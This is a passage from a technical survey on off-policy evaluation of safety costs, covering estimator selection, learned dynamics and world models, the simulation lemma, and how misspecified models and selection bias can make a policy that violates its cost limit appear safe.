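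SLOPE can therefore hide a wrong model more completely than MAGIC with the 50% interval, because SLOPE discards all the reweighted evidence when it selects the model, while MAGIC keeps part of it. Narrower intervals would reduce this risk, but SLOPE would then choose the noisier estimate more often, and its guarantee depends on intervals wide enough to hold with high probability.

### Other ways to choose or combine estimators

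SLOPE also needs a reliable ordering. *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation* (2024) considers SLOPE impractical for choosing between different kinds of estimator, since it may be unclear which has the lower variance. The same paper reviews a 2021 method by Saito and colleagues for logs from several behaviour policies. The method treats one of these policies as the target, computes its value directly from its own runs, and selects the estimator that comes closest to that value. The best estimator for that policy may not be the best for the real target. For example, if all the past policies were cautious, a model that is accurate about slow actions but wrong about fast ones would score well.

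*OPERA* (2024) drops the requirement that candidates form a sequence. It combines the outputs of any set of estimators into a weighted sum with low estimated mean squared error, and it was more accurate than earlier approaches on several benchmark tasks. As with MAGIC, the blend's reliability depends on the error estimates used to set its weights. Resampling the log shows how much an estimator varies, but it can miss the bias of a misspecified model, which gives roughly the same wrong answer on every resample.

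Another approach is to test the cost-to-go function before using it. A correct cost-to-go function satisfies the Bellman equation, the recursion that defines it, and a candidate's Bellman residual is the amount by which it fails to do so. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) proposes LSTD-Tournament, which selects a candidate by checking this equation approximately. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026) describes the method as a series of pairwise comparisons that use the candidates themselves as test functions, which avoids fitting and tuning a separate set of tests. It presents the method as a simpler alternative to Bellman-residual validation, which estimates every candidate's mean squared residual and picks the candidate with the smallest.

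A model with a small residual on the log can still have a large error for the target policy. For a single decision, the residual is the model's error in predicting cost. The wrong model in the running example has a mean squared error of 0.0040 over the logged actions, because it is exact for slow. A second model, which predicts 0.28 for fast and 0.10 for slow, has a mean squared error of 0.0058. A selector that averages squared error over the logged actions would choose the wrong model, which estimates the target policy's cost at 0.092. The second model's estimate, 0.262, is nearly correct.

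Researchers estimating treatment effects face a similar choice between a small unbiased dataset, such as a randomised trial, and a large one that may be biased. *Data fusion for efficiency gain in ATE estimation*, a 2024 review with simulations, finds that the usual way of estimating the error-minimising weight gives the biased source too little weight on average, which makes the estimator conservative. In the running example, the corresponding rule would use the squared difference between WDR and the model as the squared bias. Because this difference includes WDR's noise, it overstates the bias on average. With 100 logs it averages 0.049, while the true squared bias is 0.032, and a blend based on that average would come to 0.226, above the limit. Thomas and Brunskill rejected this rule because it treats noise as bias. When the model is too optimistic, however, overstating its bias makes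 the cost estimate safer, because the blend gives the model less weight.

*Prediction-Powered Data Fusion for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2026) chooses the blending weights on one set of samples and computes the estimate on another, because doing both on the same samples can bias the result. Splitting the log this way in MAGIC would prevent a chance run of harmless fast decisions from both lowering the WDR estimate and raising the model's weight. However, each task would have fewer samples, and with a small log MAGIC would still give more weight to the model.

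*Empirical Bayes Rebiasing* (2026) starts from a low-variance estimate and a noisy but unbiased estimate of its bias, which are also the two parts of DR. It models the distribution of biases and uses it to decide how much of each correction to apply. An operator who evaluates many policies with the same kind of cost model could learn this distribution from them. If the cost model is accurate for most of those policies but badly wrong for one, the method could shrink that policy's correction, even though it needs correcting most.

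*Introducing the b-value* (2026) leaves the size of the bias to the analyst's judgement. It combines an unbiased estimate with possibly biased ones and shows how the confidence interval changes as the assumed bound on the bias grows. The bound is in standard errors of the unbiased estimate. In the running example, with DR as the unbiased estimate, the model's true bias is 1.3 standard errors at 100 logs and 4.0 at 1,000, so a bound just wide enough at 100 logs would be far too narrow at 1,000. The method does not identify the correct bound, but it shows how large the model's error can be before the decision to approve a policy changes.

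## Learned dynamics models as simulators of safety cost

A blended estimate relies most on its model when runs are long, because the importance ratios are largest then. Actions in a long run also affect later states, so a model of immediate cost is not enough. An analyst can instead learn a dynamics model, which predicts the next state, and use it as a simulator where the target policy can act without harming anyone. This is a direct method, in which the analyst does not use the logs to correct the estimate afterwards, so its accuracy depends on how well they fit the model.

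### Rolling out the target policy

Zhang, Paine and colleagues (2021), in *Autoregressive Dynamics Models for Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, set out the usual procedure. The analyst fits transition probabilities $\hat P(s'|s,a)$ and a cost function $\hat c(s,a)$ to the log, normally by maximum likelihood, which selects the model that makes the logged outcomes most probable. Each simulated run starts from a logged initial state. The target policy draws an action, the model supplies the cost and draws the next state, and this repeats for $H$ steps. With $m$ simulated runs, and tildes marking simulated states and actions, the estimate is

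$$\hat J_{\text{roll}}=\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}\,\hat c\big(\tilde s^{(k)}_t,\tilde a^{(k)}_t\big).$$

Zhang and colleagues monitor the standard error of this average. The standard error measures only the noise from running finitely many simulations, so running more can make it arbitrarily small. In the running example, a million simulated decisions with the wrong model give an estimated cost of 0.092 with a standard error of 0.0003, but the true cost is 0.272.

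Fitted Q evaluation learns the cost-to-go function directly, so the analyst has to repeat the fit for every new target policy. A dynamics model needs only one fit per environment for all policies, which Zhang and colleagues consider a major advantage. Simulated runs also show how harm comes about, which a single cost-to-go number does not. However, the dynamics model has to predict the whole state, including features unrelated to harm, and each prediction becomes its input at the next step. Fitted Q evaluation also builds on its own earlier predictions, but every regression starts from a logged state.

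*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) compares error bounds for simulation and direct prediction, with outcomes scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Simulating $H$ steps and then scoring the result has an error of at most $\min\{1,H\varepsilon_{\text{sim}}\}+\varepsilon_{\text{eval}}$, where $\varepsilon_{\text{sim}}$ is the one-step simulation error and $\varepsilon_{\text{eval}}$ is the scoring error. The bound for a direct predictor is a single term without $H$. The direct predictor is not necessarily more accurate, because that term is defined as its total error, which can be large if the predictor is fitted to a cautious policy's log.

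### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma relates a model's one-step errors to the error in its estimate for a whole run. Liu, Raghu and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, credit it to a 2002 paper by Kearns and Singh. To derive it for cost, let $V_t(s)$ be the true expected cost from step $t$ onwards under the target policy, and let $\hat V_t(s)$ be the same quantity inside the model. Their difference is

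$$\hat V_t(s)-V_t(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\hat c-c+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\hat V_{t+1}(s')]-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[V_{t+1}(s')]\Big].$$

Adding and subtracting $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_P[\hat V_{t+1}(s')]$ splits it into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\underbrace{\hat c-c}_{\text{cost error}}+\gamma\underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}-\mathbb{E}_P\big)[\hat V_{t+1}(s')]}_{\text{transition error}}+\gamma\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_P\big[\hat V_{t+1}(s')-V_{t+1}(s')\big]}_{\text{same difference, one step later}}\Big].$$

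The last part has the same form as the left-hand side, so the same step applies to it again, and so on to the end of the run. If the starting states are right, the result is

$$\hat J_c-J_c=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}\Big(\hat c(s_t,a_t)-c(s_t,a_t)+\gamma\big(\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}-\mathbb{E}_P\big)[\hat V_{t+1}(s')]\Big)\right].$$

Here $\hat J_c$ is the model's cost estimate with unlimited simulated runs. The equation is exact, and it averages the model's one-step errors over the states and actions that the target policy reaches in the real environment.

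To turn it into a bound, let $\varepsilon_c$ be the largest cost error and $\varepsilon_P$ the largest total variation distance between the true and modelled next-state probabilities. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences. If true and modelled costs lie between 0 and $c_{\max}$ at each step, then $\hat V_{t+1}$ is at most $(H-t)\,c_{\max}$, and without discounting

$$\big|\hat J_c-J_c\big|\le H\varepsilon_c+\varepsilon_P\,c_{\max}\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}.$$

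The transition term grows with the square of the horizon because an early mistake can change the cost of every later step. If harm can happen only once, both in the model and in reality, $\hat V_{t+1}$ never exceeds 1, so the term grows linearly.

Suppose the controller makes 100 decisions per run, and a crash costs 1 and ends the run. Each decision leads to a crash with probability 0.004 under the target policy, but the model puts this probability at 0.002. The true cost is $1-0.996^{100}=0.330$ and the model's estimate is $1-0.998^{100}=0.181$. With a limit of 0.20, the policy passes on the model's estimate although its true cost is above the limit. The error is 0.002 for one decision, about 0.019 for ten and 0.149 for a hundred, where the bound is 100 × 0.002 = 0.20. The mistake would be hard to notice one step at a time, since 1,000 decisions produce four crashes on average and the model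 predicts two.

The model's error grows faster with the number of steps when a fault is lasting. If the same event broke the brakes and added a cost of 1 at every later step, the model would underestimate the total cost by 8.2 over 100 steps and by 27 over 200.

For infinite discounted runs, the same argument bounds the transition part of the error by $\gamma\,\varepsilon_P c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$. At $\gamma=0.99$, this bound exceeds the largest possible cost once $\varepsilon_P$ is above about 0.01, which makes it uninformative. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the original lemma has this weakness at high discount factors and derive the tightest possible version. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from their result that improvement has to come from how the analyst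 fits the model, because sharper analysis can add little.

When states are continuous and transitions deterministic, a simulated run can also drift away from the real one exponentially fast. *Combining Parametric and Nonparametric Models for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Gottesman, Liu and colleagues, 2019) bounds the distance between the two using the Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states. With a one-step error of 0.01, the bound after 50 steps is 0.10 for $L=0.9$, 0.50 for $L=1$ and 11.6 for $L=1.1$. This bound assumes that the real and simulated runs share the same actions. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) lets the policy respond to the simulated state, and its bound is worse when the policy reacts more sharply to small differences.

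### Why prediction error on the log can mislead

The exact equation above averages over the target policy's states, whereas an analyst would normally judge a dynamics model by its average error on logged transitions. In the one-decision example, the two averages differed by a factor of at most nine. Over several steps, the policies also reach different states, and the factor multiplies from step to step.

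Suppose three fast decisions in a row overheat the brakes. The behaviour policy does this in one run in 1,000 and the target policy in 73% of runs. Suppose also that the model underestimates the probability of harm at the fourth decision by 0.5 when the brakes are hot and is exact otherwise. Its average error at that step is then 0.0005 on the log and 0.36 under the target policy, 729 times as much. Held-out data are unlikely to reveal this error because they come from the same behaviour policy. A log of 1,000 runs contains about one run with hot brakes, and a random fifth set aside for validation would probably contain none.

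Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, make the dependence explicit. They bound the error of a model-based estimate by

$$2\sqrt2\,H\,c_{\max}\sqrt{\varepsilon_0+\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\big[\rho_{1:t}\,\varepsilon(s_t,a_t)\big]},$$

where $\varepsilon(s,a)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the modelled next-state distribution is from the true one, and $\varepsilon_0$ is the same measure for starting states. The cumulative ratio multiplies every error, so a low average on the log guarantees little when the ratios are large. Hanna and colleagues also find the bound too loose to serve as a safety margin in practice.

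Held-out accuracy can still help identify models that evaluate policies well. Zhang and colleagues trained 96 dynamics models on each of four control tasks and compared each model's held-out likelihood with the correlation between its estimated returns and the true returns across many policies. The models with the best likelihoods generally gave accurate evaluations, but among the weaker models, likelihood was a poor predictor of evaluation accuracy. Correlation also ignores any constant error, so this result does not show that a model with a good likelihood estimates the level of cost correctly.

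### Representation balancing

The direct remedy is to weight each logged transition by its cumulative ratio when fitting the model. Liu and colleagues point out that this reintroduces the variance the model was meant to avoid. For deterministic target policies, they instead fit a neural network to an objective with several parts.

One part of the training loss is the ordinary prediction loss on the whole log. Another is the prediction loss on runs that have followed the target policy so far. If 50 of 1,000 runs still match at step $t$, each gets a weight of 20. These weights depend only on the overall frequency of matching runs, so they vary less than importance ratios and do not require a known behaviour policy. The network also converts each state into an internal representation, and a third term penalises differences in distribution between the representations of states where the log follows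 the target policy and those where it departs from it. If the two groups have similar representations, what the network learns from the first should carry over to the second. A final term penalises model complexity.

The table gives root mean squared errors from their experiments, with relative errors for HIV. The two control problems used 1,024 logged runs, and the HIV treatment simulator used 50.

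| Problem (average run length) | Balanced model | Ordinary model | DR with balanced model | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole (190) | 0.41 | 0.75 | 1.36 | 194.5 |
| Cart Pole (23) | 0.078 | 0.125 | 0.021 | 2.86 |
| Mountain Car (150) | 12.3 | 17.2 | 135.8 | 149.7 |
| HIV | 0.062 | 0.067 | – | 0.95 |

Balancing reduced the ordinary model's error in every case, though only slightly for HIV. On long runs, adding the doubly robust (DR) correction made the estimate worse because the ratios had grown too large. On short runs, the correction cut the error by almost three quarters.

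Removing the ordinary loss on the whole log raised the error on long Cart Pole runs from 0.41 to 41.8. The behaviour policy chose between two actions and acted at random on 20% of steps, so it agreed with the target policy about 90% of the time. After 50 steps, only about five of the 1,024 runs would still match. Liu and colleagues also report that the representation penalty had less effect than the reweighting. Their estimate converges to the true value only if the chosen model class contains a model that fits perfectly, so the method reduces the effect of a mismatch between policies but does not correct for a misspecified model class.

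### Mixing a fitted model with logged transitions

Gottesman and colleagues combine two kinds of dynamics model. A parametric model, such as a neural network, generalises to new states but may be wrong everywhere. A nonparametric model searches the logged states where the controller took the same action, finds the one closest to the current state, and uses what happened next as its prediction. It is accurate only where data are plentiful.

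At every simulated step, the method estimates the error of both the nonparametric and the parametric model. For the nonparametric model, the estimate is the distance to the nearest logged state multiplied by a local Lipschitz constant. For the parametric model, it is the largest error on nearby logged transitions. A simple version uses the model with the smaller estimated error at each step. The full version uses a tree search to choose the sequence of models that minimises the error bound for the whole run. In one constructed example, the simple version did worse than either model alone because its first choice led to states that neither model predicted well. Its error was 39.5, compared with 32.5 and 39 for the individual models. The full version reduced the error to 17.

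The mixture can fail where the log lacks data. In another example, an agent crosses a map against a wind that gets stronger towards the top, and each step costs 1. The target policy needs 40 steps on average. The parametric model leaves out the wind and estimates 18. In the nonparametric model, the agent never reaches the goal because the log has no transitions along part of the route, so the estimated cost is infinite. The mixture estimates 31, which is much closer but still too low, because the method has to use the windless model where data are missing. With a limit of 35 steps, the policy would pass even though its true average is over the limit.

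When no logged transition is nearby, the method always uses the parametric model, on the assumption that it will extrapolate better. A pessimistic bound would instead raise the estimated cost in these states.

The planned mixture was slightly more accurate than the parametric model in simulators of cancer and HIV treatment. In the cancer simulator, its relative error was 0.019, compared with 0.021 for the parametric model and 0.22 for the weighted doubly robust estimator. In the HIV simulator, the errors were 0.63, 0.65 and 0.99, respectively.

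The error estimates assume deterministic transitions, which is a serious restriction when harm is random. In the running example, copying the outcome of a randomly chosen logged fast run would produce harm about 30% of the time, so the nonparametric model would give roughly the right cost. But when harm follows one of two nearly identical states and not the other, the estimated Lipschitz constant becomes very large, and the method could then choose a wrong parametric model over the nonparametric one.

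### Autoregressive dynamics models

Zhang and colleagues change the form of the model instead of the data it learns from. Standard neural dynamics models predict a mean and a variance for each dimension of the next state and treat the dimensions as independent once the state and action are known. An autoregressive model predicts them one at a time, with each prediction conditional on the ones before:

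$$\hat P(s'|s,a)=\prod_{i}\hat P\big(s'_i\,|\,s,a,s'_1,\dots,s'_{i-1}\big).$$

Harm often depends on a combination of features. Suppose a robot arm injures someone only when it is both fully extended and moving fast, and these two conditions always occur together, 10% of the time. A model that treats them as independent predicts the combination 1% of the time, a tenth of the true rate. If the two conditions never occurred together, the same model would overestimate the risk.

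Zhang and colleagues tested both designs on nine simulated control tasks with logs of 40,000 to 3 million transitions. The autoregressive models had better held-out likelihoods on all nine, and small ones beat large standard models. The autoregressive models also had the best median rank correlation, regret and absolute error of any evaluation method tested; of these measures, absolute error matters most for a fixed cost limit. On the humanoid running task, their rank correlation with true returns was 0.90, compared with 0.35 for the standard model. But on a task that involves turning an object with a finger, the best version of fitted Q evaluation had a rank correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.57 for the autoregressive model, and on one object-insertion task the autoregressive model's correlation was negative.

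The setting was unfavourable to importance sampling and DR. The logs did not include the behaviour policy, so methods that needed its probabilities had to estimate them.

### Fitting the model for evaluation

A maximum-likelihood fit treats every logged transition as equally important, whether or not it affects the cost estimate. Voloshin, Jiang and Yue (2021), in *Minimax Model Learning*, derive their objective from the evaluation error itself. They start from the exact equation above, with immediate rewards known, and reweight it so that it averages over the log. The weight is the marginal density ratio, which is how much more often the target policy visits a state and action than the behaviour policy does. For a candidate ratio $w$ and a candidate function $V$ for the later cost, the loss is

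$$\mathcal{L}(w,V,\hat P)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\Big[w(s,a)\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\hat P(\cdot|s,a)}[V(x)]-V(s')\Big)\Big].$$

The evaluation error equals $\gamma\mathcal{L}$ when the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is computed with the true ratio and the model's own later costs. Because the analyst cannot know the true ratio without knowing the dynamics, they specify a class of plausible ratios and a class of plausible functions, then choose the model with the smallest worst-case loss over both. If the classes contain the right pair for every candidate model, the evaluation error is at most $\gamma$ times that worst-case loss. Otherwise, the bound has an extra term for the shortfall.

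In the running example, suppose the model must assign the same probability of harm, $p$, to both actions, and let $V$ be 1 after harm and 0 otherwise. Maximum likelihood sets both $p$ and the estimated cost to 0.048, the log's average. With the true ratios of 9 for fast and 0.111 for slow, the loss is $p-0.272$. The best choice is therefore $p=0.272$, which gives the right cost even though the model is wrong about both actions.

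The result depends on which ratios the analyst allows. If the class also contains a constant ratio of 1, which corresponds to the behaviour policy, fitting the model means balancing $|p-0.272|$ against $|p-0.048|$. The fitted value is 0.160, under the limit of 0.20, so an operator who looked only at the estimate would accept the policy. But the worst-case loss is 0.112, so the guarantee still allows a cost as high as 0.272. Voloshin and colleagues describe the same tradeoff, in which a larger class of ratios protects against more kinds of mismatch but makes any single evaluation less accurate.

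In a version of Cart Pole with a more demanding reward, minimax fitting reduced evaluation error by nearly an order of magnitude compared with maximum likelihood. In a linear control problem with random noise, where every candidate model was deterministic, it selected the wrong dynamics because they compensated for the missing noise. Such a model can give the right cost for one policy and still be a poor simulator for finding another, so some of the convenience of using a single model for all policies is lost.

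### World models compared with real outcomes

In robotics, the dynamics model is now often a world model, a video generator that predicts what the robot's cameras would record after each action. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) runs policies in such a model and uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to judge whether each run succeeded. The scores preserved the ranking of the policies, although realistic interaction with objects remained difficult to simulate.

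Most of this work measures task success, so the closest equivalent to safety cost is the failure rate, which gives every failure a cost of 1. *WorldEval* (2025) used more than 1,000 real trials and found a strong correlation between simulated and real success. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88, and its predicted types of failure broadly matched the real ones. It used 20 real trials per policy, so a measured success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) trained a world model on both failures and successes. Across six policies and 540 evaluations, its predicted success rates correlated with the real ones at 0.983. However, the model received the action sequences that the policies had produced in the matched sessions. A test before deployment is harder because the policy must respond to generated images,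 and an early error in those images can change every later action.

*GigaWorld-1* (2026) defines a good evaluator as one that preserves the ranking, success rates and risk profile of real policies, but names correlation across policies as a key measure. Predicted failure rates can still be too high or too low when the correlation is high and the ranking is correct.

Studies that measure the level of success often find world models too optimistic. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that both models it tested made tasks easier than they were in reality, based on five real runs for each policy and task. In *DreamTrue* (2026), baseline models showed the robot completing tasks after its grasp had failed. According to the fitted line, a policy with a true success rate of 20% would appear to succeed 27.2% of the time. Further training reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage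 points and nearly eliminated the average bias, but the remaining error for a typical condition is about as large as that 7.2-point gap. *DreamTrue* took its reference outcomes from a conventional simulator, not from real robots.

*WorldFailBench* (2026) examines changes that turn a robot's success into failure, such as moving a basket it has to reach. For pairs of nearby conditions in the simulated benchmark RoboTwin, 95.2% of the world models' responses understated the change in success rate. Even the model that tracked overall success best did not reliably capture these transitions. An operator who used such a model to find where a policy becomes dangerous would probably judge some dangerous conditions to be safe.

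In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), researchers edited images of scenes to add hazards, ran a policy in video generated from those images and looked for unsafe behaviour. When they recreated the scenes with real props, they observed the unsafe behaviours that the video model had predicted. This supports using a world model to find hazards, but the researchers checked only the violations that the model predicted. An estimate of safety cost also needs to include violations the model missed.

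The judge can introduce further errors. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that an automated judge is a second model that also needs evaluation. If a judge misses three in ten harms and raises no false alarms, even a perfect simulation of the running example gives an estimated cost of 0.190.

### Correcting a simulator with real trials

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses real outcomes to correct the simulated estimate. Its method, SureSim, runs the policy in many simulated scenes and repeats a random selection of them on a real robot. It combines the two with prediction-powered inference, a statistical method for data that include a model's predictions. In its basic form, the estimate is

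$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f(x_j)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i-f(x_i)\big),$$

where $f(x)$ is the simulated outcome in scene $x$ and $Y$ the real one. This is the one-step DR formula with every ratio equal to 1, because the target policy itself produces the real outcomes. The correction removes the simulator's bias on average and supports valid confidence intervals.

The gain in precision depends on whether the simulator predicts harm in the same scenes where the robot causes it. Suppose the simulator predicts harm in 9.2% of scenes, the true rate is 27.2%, and the operator runs 100 real trials and unlimited simulations. The real trials alone give a standard error of 0.045. The combined estimate lowers this to 0.038 if every simulated harm also occurs in reality, but raises it to 0.053 if simulated and real harms are unrelated.

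Those 100 trials would also cause about 27 real harms, which off-policy evaluation is supposed to prevent. SureSim is therefore better suited to failures that can be repeated with little harm, such as a robot dropping a block, than to injuries to drivers or patients.

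## How a wrong model makes a violated limit look satisfied

Correcting a simulator requires real trials. If an operator cannot accept the harm those trials would cause, only the logs are available. Logs from a cautious behaviour policy tend to omit the most dangerous cases, so a model fitted to them is more likely to underestimate cost than overestimate it. An optimiser that compares many policies by estimated cost makes the underestimation worse, because it favours the policies whose costs the model underestimates most.

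### Missing variables

A log that omits a variable can merge safe situations with dangerous ones. Suppose the road is icy half the time, and going fast leads to harm with probability 0.10 on a dry road and 0.50 on ice. The average is 0.30, as in the running example. Human drivers produced the log, which does not record the road surface. They could see the ice, so they went fast in 19% of dry runs but only 1% of icy ones, which is still 10% overall.

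Dry roads account for 95% of the logged fast runs, so the harm rate among fast runs is 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.12. A model fitted to these runs will predict 0.12 for fast runs, no matter how many there are. The target policy goes fast 90% of the time whatever the road surface. Its true cost is 0.272, but the model's estimate is 0.9 × 0.12 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.110. Held-out runs from the same drivers would not reveal the error, because the model predicts those runs correctly. If the drivers had ignored the ice, the model would have learned the correct rate, 0.30.

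Importance sampling has the same error if the analyst estimates the drivers' probabilities from this log. The overall probability of going fast is 0.10, so the ratio is 9 and the average estimate is again 0.110. If a program instead made the decisions and recorded the probability it used each time, 0.19 or 0.01, the ratios are 4.7 and 90, and importance sampling averages 0.272 even though the road surface is still missing. But only about five runs in 1,000 are fast runs on ice, so the standard error is 0.143.

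In longer runs, a missing variable can make the model's estimates wrong even when the behaviour policy could not observe it either. This happens in Thomas and Brunskill's ModelFail, where an earlier action determines the hidden state.

### Rare harms in regression and classification

A model that averages over similar actions can underestimate harm when only a few of those actions are dangerous. Suppose a controller chooses a following distance of up to 20 metres, and the probability of harm is 0.6 below 5 metres and zero above. The behaviour policy chooses less than 5 metres 10% of the time, so a model that makes one prediction for the whole range predicts 0.06. A target policy that chooses less than 5 metres half the time has a true cost of 0.30, but the model still predicts 0.06. More data would not correct the error, because the model is misspecified.

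*Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes a related problem with cost models that classify states as safe or unsafe. Violations usually make up a small part of the data, so a classifier that labels every state safe can still be accurate overall.

In the running example, 48 of 1,000 logged runs end in harm, so a classifier that labels every run safe is right 95.2% of the time. No classifier that sees only the action can do better, because even fast runs are harmless 70% of the time. If the analyst estimates cost from these labels, every policy has an estimated cost of zero. Using predicted probabilities instead avoids this error. A model that outputs 0.30 for fast and 0.02 for slow gives the right cost, although both probabilities are too low for an "unsafe" label.

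Liu and colleagues use an ensemble of decision trees as the classifier and store safe and unsafe data separately so that they can limit the ratio of safe to unsafe examples in training. This suits their planner, which looks for action sequences with no predicted violations. But rebalancing makes the estimated cost too high to compare with a fixed limit. If the analyst trains on all 48 harmful runs and a random 48 of the 952 safe ones, the predicted probability of harm rises to 0.89 for fast and 0.29 for slow, and the target policy's estimated cost is 0.834. Multiplying the predicted odds by 48/952, the fraction of safe runs kept, restores the original probabilities.

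### Actions the behaviour policy avoided

When the log contains no examples of an action, the predicted harm for that action depends on the form of the model. Suppose the probability of harm doubles with every extra 10 km/h, from 0.01 at 30 km/h to 0.02 at 40, 0.04 at 50 and 0.32 at 80. The behaviour policy drives at 30, 40 and 50 km/h equally often, and the analyst fits a straight line to the data. The line is within 0.004 of the true probability at every logged speed. The target policy prefers 80 km/h, where the line predicts 0.083 instead of 0.32, so the policy appears to satisfy a limit of 0.20.

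The analyst would need roughly 7,000 logged runs at 40 km/h before the straight line's largest error on the log reached two standard errors. A smaller log would not clearly show that the line was wrong, let alone how wrong it was at 80 km/h.

The direction of the error depends on the shape of the true curve. If harm levelled off above 50 km/h, the line would overestimate it. But a cautious driver stays below the speeds at which harm starts to rise steeply, so the log tends to cover the flat part of the curve. A line fitted there will underestimate harm at higher speeds.

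### Logs without violations

Some logs contain no violations because somebody prevented them. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline with Limited Violation Data* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people collecting robot data who stop the robot whenever it is about to hit an obstacle. The last recorded state is safe, but the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle. The paper calls such states safe but infeasible, meaning that no violation has happened yet but one is unavoidable within a few steps.

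If a supervisor in the running example stopped every run that was about to end in harm, every recorded cost would be zero, and the cost model, importance sampling and the doubly robust (DR) estimator would all return zero for every policy. An analyst with a record of the interventions could count each one as a harm. The estimate would then be right, at 0.272, if every intervention had prevented a harm, but it would be 0.544 if the supervisor had stepped in twice as often as necessary for both actions.

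Xue and colleagues tested existing algorithms on 17 simulated robot tasks after removing all unsafe data from the training logs. They then combined three of these algorithms with their own method, PROCO. A cost of at most 1 on their scale counts as safe.

| Algorithm | Average cost, alone | Safe tasks, alone | Average cost, with PROCO | Safe tasks, with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 10.70 | 0 of 17 | 0.60 | 15 of 17 |
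| CAPS | 4.96 | 1 of 17 | 0.69 | 12 of 17 |
| LSPC | 6.99 | 2 of 17 | 1.44 | 8 of 17 |

Even behaviour cloning, which only imitates the actions logged in safe runs, had an average cost of 4.44 and was not safe on any task.

PROCO gets the missing information from outside the log. A large language model converts a written description of the safety constraint into a cost function, and is prompted to mark states close to a violation as unsafe too. PROCO then runs the policy in a learned dynamics model, keeps the simulated runs that reach an unsafe state, and learns from them which earlier states lead to unsafe ones.

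In one task, a four-legged robot had to move around a circle without crossing boundaries on either side. FISOR alone did not identify which logged states led to a crossing, so its policy chose high-reward actions, left the region the log covered and crossed the boundaries. With PROCO, FISOR identified the states near the boundaries as infeasible, and its policy had no violations.

The improvement in safety reduced reward, with FISOR's average reward falling from 0.50 to 0.14. PROCO also needed some violation data. Xue and colleagues kept 100 unsafe examples per task to check the generated cost function, and a version without these checks had poor safety. The generated function is deliberately too strict. This can help a policy avoid all violations, but the function's average does not estimate $J_c$, so an operator cannot compare it with a limit such as 0.20.

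### Choosing the lowest of many estimates

Choosing between policies introduces a bias even if every estimate is right on average. Suppose an operator estimates the costs of $k$ policies that all have the same true cost $\mu$, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. The lowest estimate averages

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_i\hat J_i\right]=\mu-\sigma m_k,\qquad m_k=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,k\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{k-1}\,dx,$$

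where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. The number $m_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ standard normal draws $Z_1,\dots,Z_k$, and by symmetry the expected minimum is $-m_k$. For any $t>0$, Jensen's inequality gives

$$e^{t m_k}\le\mathbb{E}\left[e^{t\max_i Z_i}\right]\le\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbb{E}\left[e^{tZ_i}\right]=k\,e^{t^2/2}.$$

Taking logarithms, dividing by $t$ and setting $t=\sqrt{2\ln k}$ gives $m_k\le\sqrt{2\ln k}$. The bias therefore grows slowly with the number of policies, but it already matters with a few dozen.

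The table applies this to policies that all have the same true cost as the target policy, 0.272. The standard deviation is 0.0446, which is the standard error of DR with the wrong cost model and 1,000 logs.

| Policies compared | $m_k$ | Average of the lowest estimate | Chance that at least one estimate is below 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.272 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.564 | 0.247 | 10% |
| 10 | 1.539 | 0.203 | 42% |
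| 100 | 2.508 | 0.160 | 99.6% |
| 1,000 | 3.241 | 0.127 | almost 100% |

Every policy in the table violates the limit, yet an operator who compares 100 of them will almost certainly find one that appears to meet it.

Estimates from the same log share some of their errors, which weakens the effect. If every pair of errors has correlation $r$, the shared part shifts all the estimates together, and $\sigma$ in the formula becomes $\sigma\sqrt{1-r}$. With $r=0.75$, the lowest of 100 estimates averages 0.216 instead of 0.160.

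Operators usually want the policy with the highest reward among those that pass, not the one with the lowest cost. Suppose 100 policies with a true cost of 0.272 all earn more reward than any policy that meets the limit. About five of them will pass by chance, with an average estimated cost of 0.181. The operator will choose one of those five, no matter how many compliant policies also pass.

When $\sigma$ comes from noise, a larger log reduces it. But if the cost model is misspecified, its error also varies between policies, and an optimiser can exploit that variation no matter how large the log is.

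### Minimisation inside the cost-to-go function

Selection can also happen within a single cost estimate. Some algorithms compute the cost-to-go by assuming that the controller will take the action with the lowest estimated cost at the next step. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, point out that noise makes this minimum too low on average:

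$$\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\left[\min_{a'}\left(Q_c(s',a')+\epsilon_{a'}\right)\right]\le\min_{a'}Q_c(s',a'),$$

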